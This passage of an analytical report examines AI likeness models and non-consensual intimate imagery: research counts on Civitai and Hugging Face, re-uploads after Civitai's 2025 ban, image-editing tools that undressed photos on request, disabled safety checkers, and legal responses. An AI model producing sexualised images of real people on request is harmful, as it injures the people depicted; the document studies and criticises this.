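| Hawkins and colleagues | The tag "sexy" on "Celebrity" models | 14.5% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Explicit title, or a subject who performs in pornography | 12% |
| Wei and colleagues | Civitai's NSFW label on posted images from flagged models | About 10% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Ratings of example images in requests for real people | 7% |

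The studies' figures differ partly because they defined likeness models differently. Wei and colleagues found that 29% of models with "Deepfakes" tags also had a sexual tag, but these tags also cover photorealistic models that depict nobody in particular. Among models without "Deepfakes" tags, 13% had a sexual tag. The two kinds of tag are associated, but only weakly, with a phi coefficient (a correlation between two yes-or-no properties) of 0.17.

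The difference between tags and posted images as evidence matters more. Uploaders choose tags partly to attract searches, which can raise the number of sexual tags, and partly to avoid trouble, which lowers it. Posted images are filtered more strongly, because Civitai forbade sexual pictures of real people. The 10% therefore includes only pictures that users posted anyway and that were still on the site when the researchers collected them. No study could count the pictures that users kept private to follow the rule.

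Ghosh and colleagues classed requests for real people as explicit only if an example image had an explicit rating. But someone who commissions a LoRA adapter has to show what the person looks like, and an ordinary clothed photograph does that well. A requester who attached a clothed photograph and asked for nudity in writing would therefore be counted among the 299 non-explicit requests, so the 7% figure for explicit requests is more likely to be too low than too high.

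A model's label does not reliably show how people use it. Wei and colleagues found that 88.4% of the NSFW images on Civitai were made with models that the site had not marked as NSFW. For many of those images, the sexual content came from the prompt.

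## What happened after Civitai's ban, and what it means for open-model policy

### The rule changes of April and May 2025

Civitai tightened its rules twice in the spring of 2025, both times under pressure from payment companies. On 23 April it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It kept likeness models on the site but stopped creators from earning money on them and made them harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

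Despite these changes, Civitai lost its card processor in May and announced that it would stop taking cards on the 23rd, so users could no longer buy Buzz or start new memberships, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports. In its *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, Civitai announced the full ban, under which it was removing every model and image of a real person, whether a celebrity or a private individual, however innocent the picture. The ban also covered fan art of film characters who look like the actor. Uploaders could still access their own files for "a short period of time".

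Civitai cited two new laws as reasons for the ban, the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president had signed that week, and the EU's AI Act. Neither required a ban this broad. The US law covers intimate images, and the AI Act at that time required people to label deepfakes but didn't forbid them. Civitai also gave a more immediate reason in its announcement, saying the change was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same kind of pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

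Civitai still prohibited or restricted real-person likenesses when Wang and colleagues reviewed the hubs' policies for their 2026 study. People in the UK can't use the site. Civitai blocked them on 24 July 2025 because it considered the Online Safety Act too burdensome to comply with, according to a notice that a forum user copied into *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*.

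### Copies on Hugging Face

Some users had started saving models before the ban. They organised on Discord in early May, when Civitai signalled that more changes were coming, and by July the channel had hundreds of members. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they uploaded the models to Hugging Face. Wagner and Cetinic had given the reporter a spreadsheet of at least 50,000 likeness models that Civitai had deleted, including each file's hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that identifies it. The reporter looked up these models on an archive website and found links to more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. The copies had uninformative names, so searching for a celebrity would not have found them.

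The 50,000 figure is well above the roughly 34,000 labelled likeness models Civitai had in January. Uploads at December's pace would have added only about 11,000 by late May, so either uploading sped up or the list includes models that the earlier counts missed. At least a tenth of the deleted models were available again within two months. The true share could be much higher, since 404 Media looked at only one host and one index.

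Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. The reporter found no Hugging Face rule that explicitly forbids likeness models, whereas Hawkins and colleagues had relied on a broader clause about the consent of the people represented. Transformer then sent the company links to models, most of them explicitly made for use with two pornographic image generators. Hugging Face removed only some of them and took no action against the accounts of the most active uploaders. A spokesperson told Transformer that the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines and asked people to report any they found.

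New likeness models also appeared elsewhere, but the only count is small. Butler counted 156 adapters on 4chan, about 26 a month, compared with almost 2,400 on Civitai in December 2024. One forum can't represent all the places where people share these files, and nobody has counted the ones in private groups.

### The "Monet" study and the archive site

Wang and colleagues studied a much wider class of models. They use the term Monets for text-to-image models whose pages advertise a use that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts, and they found 23,947 of them on eight hubs. About 76% advertise nudity or sex and 38% infringe intellectual property, for example by reproducing characters from games and anime (a model can belong to more than one group). Only 935, or 3.9%, are meant to produce likenesses of real people. In 16 cases, the uploader named an online creator and said the training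 pictures came from that person's social media.

Wang and colleagues' count of 935 and the Oxford count of 34,439 models measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that 97% of likeness models had disappeared. The Oxford count includes every model with the "Celebrity" tag, while Wang and colleagues' keyword search kept only models whose pages openly advertised a harmful use. They also counted versions and copies separately, which raised their total. The 5,000 copies that 404 Media found on a single hub are the clearest sign of how much such a search can miss, because the pages gave no hint of whom the models depicted. Wang and colleagues call their total a lower bound.

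The study's abstract states that 40.76% of Monets, or 9,760 models, are "mirrored across hubs". Of these, 8,318 are on CivArchive, which lists models from other hubs and links to the files, so every entry there is a copy by design. On the other seven hubs, 1,442 of 15,629 Monets, or about 9%, carry a notice that the hub copied them from elsewhere. The abstract also states that 11.99% of Monets remain accessible after a ban, but this is the share of CivArchive's entries (997 of 8,318). Those 997 models are 4.2% of all Monets. All of them had gone from Civitai, but some uploaders may have deleted their own models.

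CivArchive grew suddenly in April 2025. It hosts 62% of the Monets that date from that month, and most of these arrived on 24 April, the day after Civitai's first rule change. Wang and colleagues suggest that the new policy affected which platform developers chose. To me, a one-day surge looks more like a bulk import by archivists than thousands of separate decisions by developers.

It also came four weeks before the ban on depicting real people, so it can't have been a response to it. On Civitai itself, the number of new Monets fell only slightly, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

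### Tools that need only a photograph

People can now make a sexual picture of a particular person without a likeness model, by giving an image-editing model a photograph and a written instruction. They don't have to collect 20 pictures, train an adapter or upload anything about the person to a hub, so a count of likeness models doesn't include any of this abuse.

Hugging Face hosts many such tools as "Spaces", web pages where anyone can run a model in the browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the watchdog group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested the models behind nine of the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked it in one plain sentence to undress the person. Seven of the models did so. With only one request per model, the test can't establish how often these tools comply, but it shows that a user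 needs no special skill.

They also had a language model read the source code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked the finished picture, and none checked the user's prompt or photograph. They would have missed any checks made outside a Space's own code.

To find out what people ask for, Bouchaud and Semenzin put their own editing Spaces online for a week. These logged each request and returned an error message instead of an image. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph. Women were the targets in 95% of these cases. The researchers classed 6.7% of the sexual requests as targeting a minor. They consider the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised the Spaces for sexual use. However, a handful of Spaces over one week may overstate or understate the usual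 share. A language model classified the requests, and the researchers checked only a subset by hand.

Recognisable people made up only 3.6% of requests. Likeness models on Civitai mostly depicted actresses, musicians and other public figures, so the editing tools seem to affect a different group of victims. However, some users may have submitted AI-generated pictures, so it is unclear how many of the unrecognised people were real.

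The findings drew a quick political response. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's high commissioner for children referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities. In a letter on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain its safeguards. According to the letter, the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers adopted, but said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. A week later, AI Forensics described on its project page a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. The prototype suggests that Hugging Face could find the worst tools without waiting for reports, but it doesn't refute the company's claim, because testing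 a tool once is easier than checking every picture it makes.

### What hosts can do

Hosts could require proof of consent. Civitai wrote in its May 2025 announcement that it was working with industry partners on ways to verify consent, which might let it bring some likeness models back. Such a check would be useful only if it confirmed consent with the person depicted, not just the uploader. People could then again share models of themselves or license their likeness to others, which is a clearly legitimate use.

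Satire is harder to accommodate. Two of the models that 404 Media found on Hugging Face depict Vladimir Putin, whom people may want to mock and who is unlikely to consent. A hub could make an exception for political leaders, but a model that can produce satirical images of a president can also produce sexual ones. Civitai's blanket ban avoids this problem but also excludes satire. Few of the known likeness models depict politicians, so the ban affects few satirical models, though most legal systems give political speech their strongest protection.

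Hawkins and colleagues' idea of banning the most active uploaders looks more promising for CivArchive than it did for Civitai, where thousands of accounts had posted likeness models. CivArchive relies heavily on Hugging Face for storage. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files behind its entries to 942 Hugging Face repositories, which belonged to only 424 accounts. Most of these files have nothing to do with real people, and a banned user can open another account. Even so, a company of Hugging Face's size could manage to review a few hundred accounts.

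Wang and colleagues also propose that hubs share the hashes of models they have removed. 404 Media's investigation came close to testing this idea, since one reporter with a list of deleted models found thousands of copies. Hugging Face could compare the shared hashes with the files it stores, whatever the files are called. But a hash identifies only exact copies, so a shared list would not detect newly trained models. CivArchive publishes no content policy and seems unlikely to take part, but many of its links would stop working if Hugging Face deleted the files.

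All three measures depend on hosts deciding what a model is for. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale argue that this is harder than judging a post or a picture, because a model both contains content and is a tool. Their example is GPT-4chan, a chatbot model that a researcher trained on 4chan posts and uploaded to Hugging Face in 2022. Hugging Face's chief executive first offered to keep it online with clearer warnings and without the interactive demo, but staff later blocked it completely. Removing a demo would do little to restrict a likeness adapter, because people download the file, but it would do a lot to restrict an image-editing Space, because its users depend on Hugging Face to run the model.

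### Safeguards in base models

In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) put more of the responsibility on the companies that build the generators. They argue that a few models made most AI-generated NCII possible, and that these models all had open weights, weak safeguards and pornography in their training data.

Kamachee and colleagues' main historical evidence is a comparison of two releases from 2022. OpenAI filtered explicit pictures out of DALL-E 2's training data, kept the model on its own servers and blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names. The researchers know of no large-scale use of DALL-E 2 to make intimate images of individuals. Four months later, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion. It had trained the model on poorly filtered web data, and users could turn off the safety filter. People soon built tools on it for making NCII. The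 two models differed in both data and access, so the comparison can't show how much filtering alone would have prevented.

A second comparison covers only open-weight video generators. On Civitai and an archive of its models, variants of Wan 2.x made up 41% of search hits for ordinary video models and 62% of those for NSFW ones. Mochi 1 made up 14% of the ordinary hits but less than 1% of the NSFW ones. Open weights alone therefore don't determine how much sexual use a model gets. The search counts don't show why Wan and Mochi differ. Kamachee and colleagues also have to assume that NSFW use in general indicates non-consensual use.

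The standard objection to filtering training data is that fine-tuning can put back what a developer removes. Kamachee and colleagues accept that no defence is perfect but argue that extra effort still deters people. But only one person has to make that effort. Once someone has trained and uploaded a pornographic version of a clean base model, everyone else can download it and add a likeness adapter, which is how the adapters that Transformer found were meant to work. Filtering would help most if hubs also refused to host the versions that undo it.

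Safety filters that ship with a model are even weaker. Wang and colleagues found Hugging Face's optional Safety Checker in only 45 of the 1,141 complete models in their dataset, and eight of those came with instructions for disabling it. But the two companies that offered 3,930 of the Monets through hosted interfaces could check prompts and images without the model maker's cooperation.

### Laws on sharing, creating and supplying

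The TAKE IT DOWN Act mainly regulates sharing. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Fanvue's *New Policy* (2026), which applies the rule on one subscription site, also promises reasonable steps against similar copies and re-uploads. These measures help people who find fake pictures of themselves online, but not obviously those who find a model that generates their likeness, because an adapter file contains weights and no pictures.

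A law against creating the images covers pictures that never leave the maker's computer. Creating them became illegal in the UK in February 2026. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women is narrower, since it requires member states to punish people who make such material and then make it public. A creation offence is hard to enforce when someone runs an open-weight model at home, though it may still deter people who know it is a crime.

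Enforcement may be the larger problem for all of these laws. A September 2026 audit of European parliamentarians found that exposure was no lower in countries with deepfake laws, which its authors interpret as an enforcement gap. That is plausible, but countries with more of a problem may also have legislated sooner. Pictures also cross borders so easily that a law could reduce the total without creating a difference between countries.

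Rules on supply would apply to the tools, which are easier to find than the pictures. The EU has gone furthest. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved an amendment to the AI Act banning AI systems that are designed to create non-consensual intimate content or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The ban was due to apply from 2 December 2026, but the Council had not yet formally adopted it when Bouchaud and Semenzin published their report in July.

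The first half of that ban would be difficult to apply to most likeness models, because their pages rarely state a sexual purpose. The second half fits a hosted editing tool well, because its operator can add a filter. But users can remove any filter that comes with downloadable weights, so a strict reading might rule out open-weight image editors altogether, including for artists who adapt them, researchers who study them and people who would rather not send family photographs to a company's server. Lawmakers could avoid much of this harm by putting the strictest duties on services that run the models and on hubs that keep hosting tools after learning what they do.
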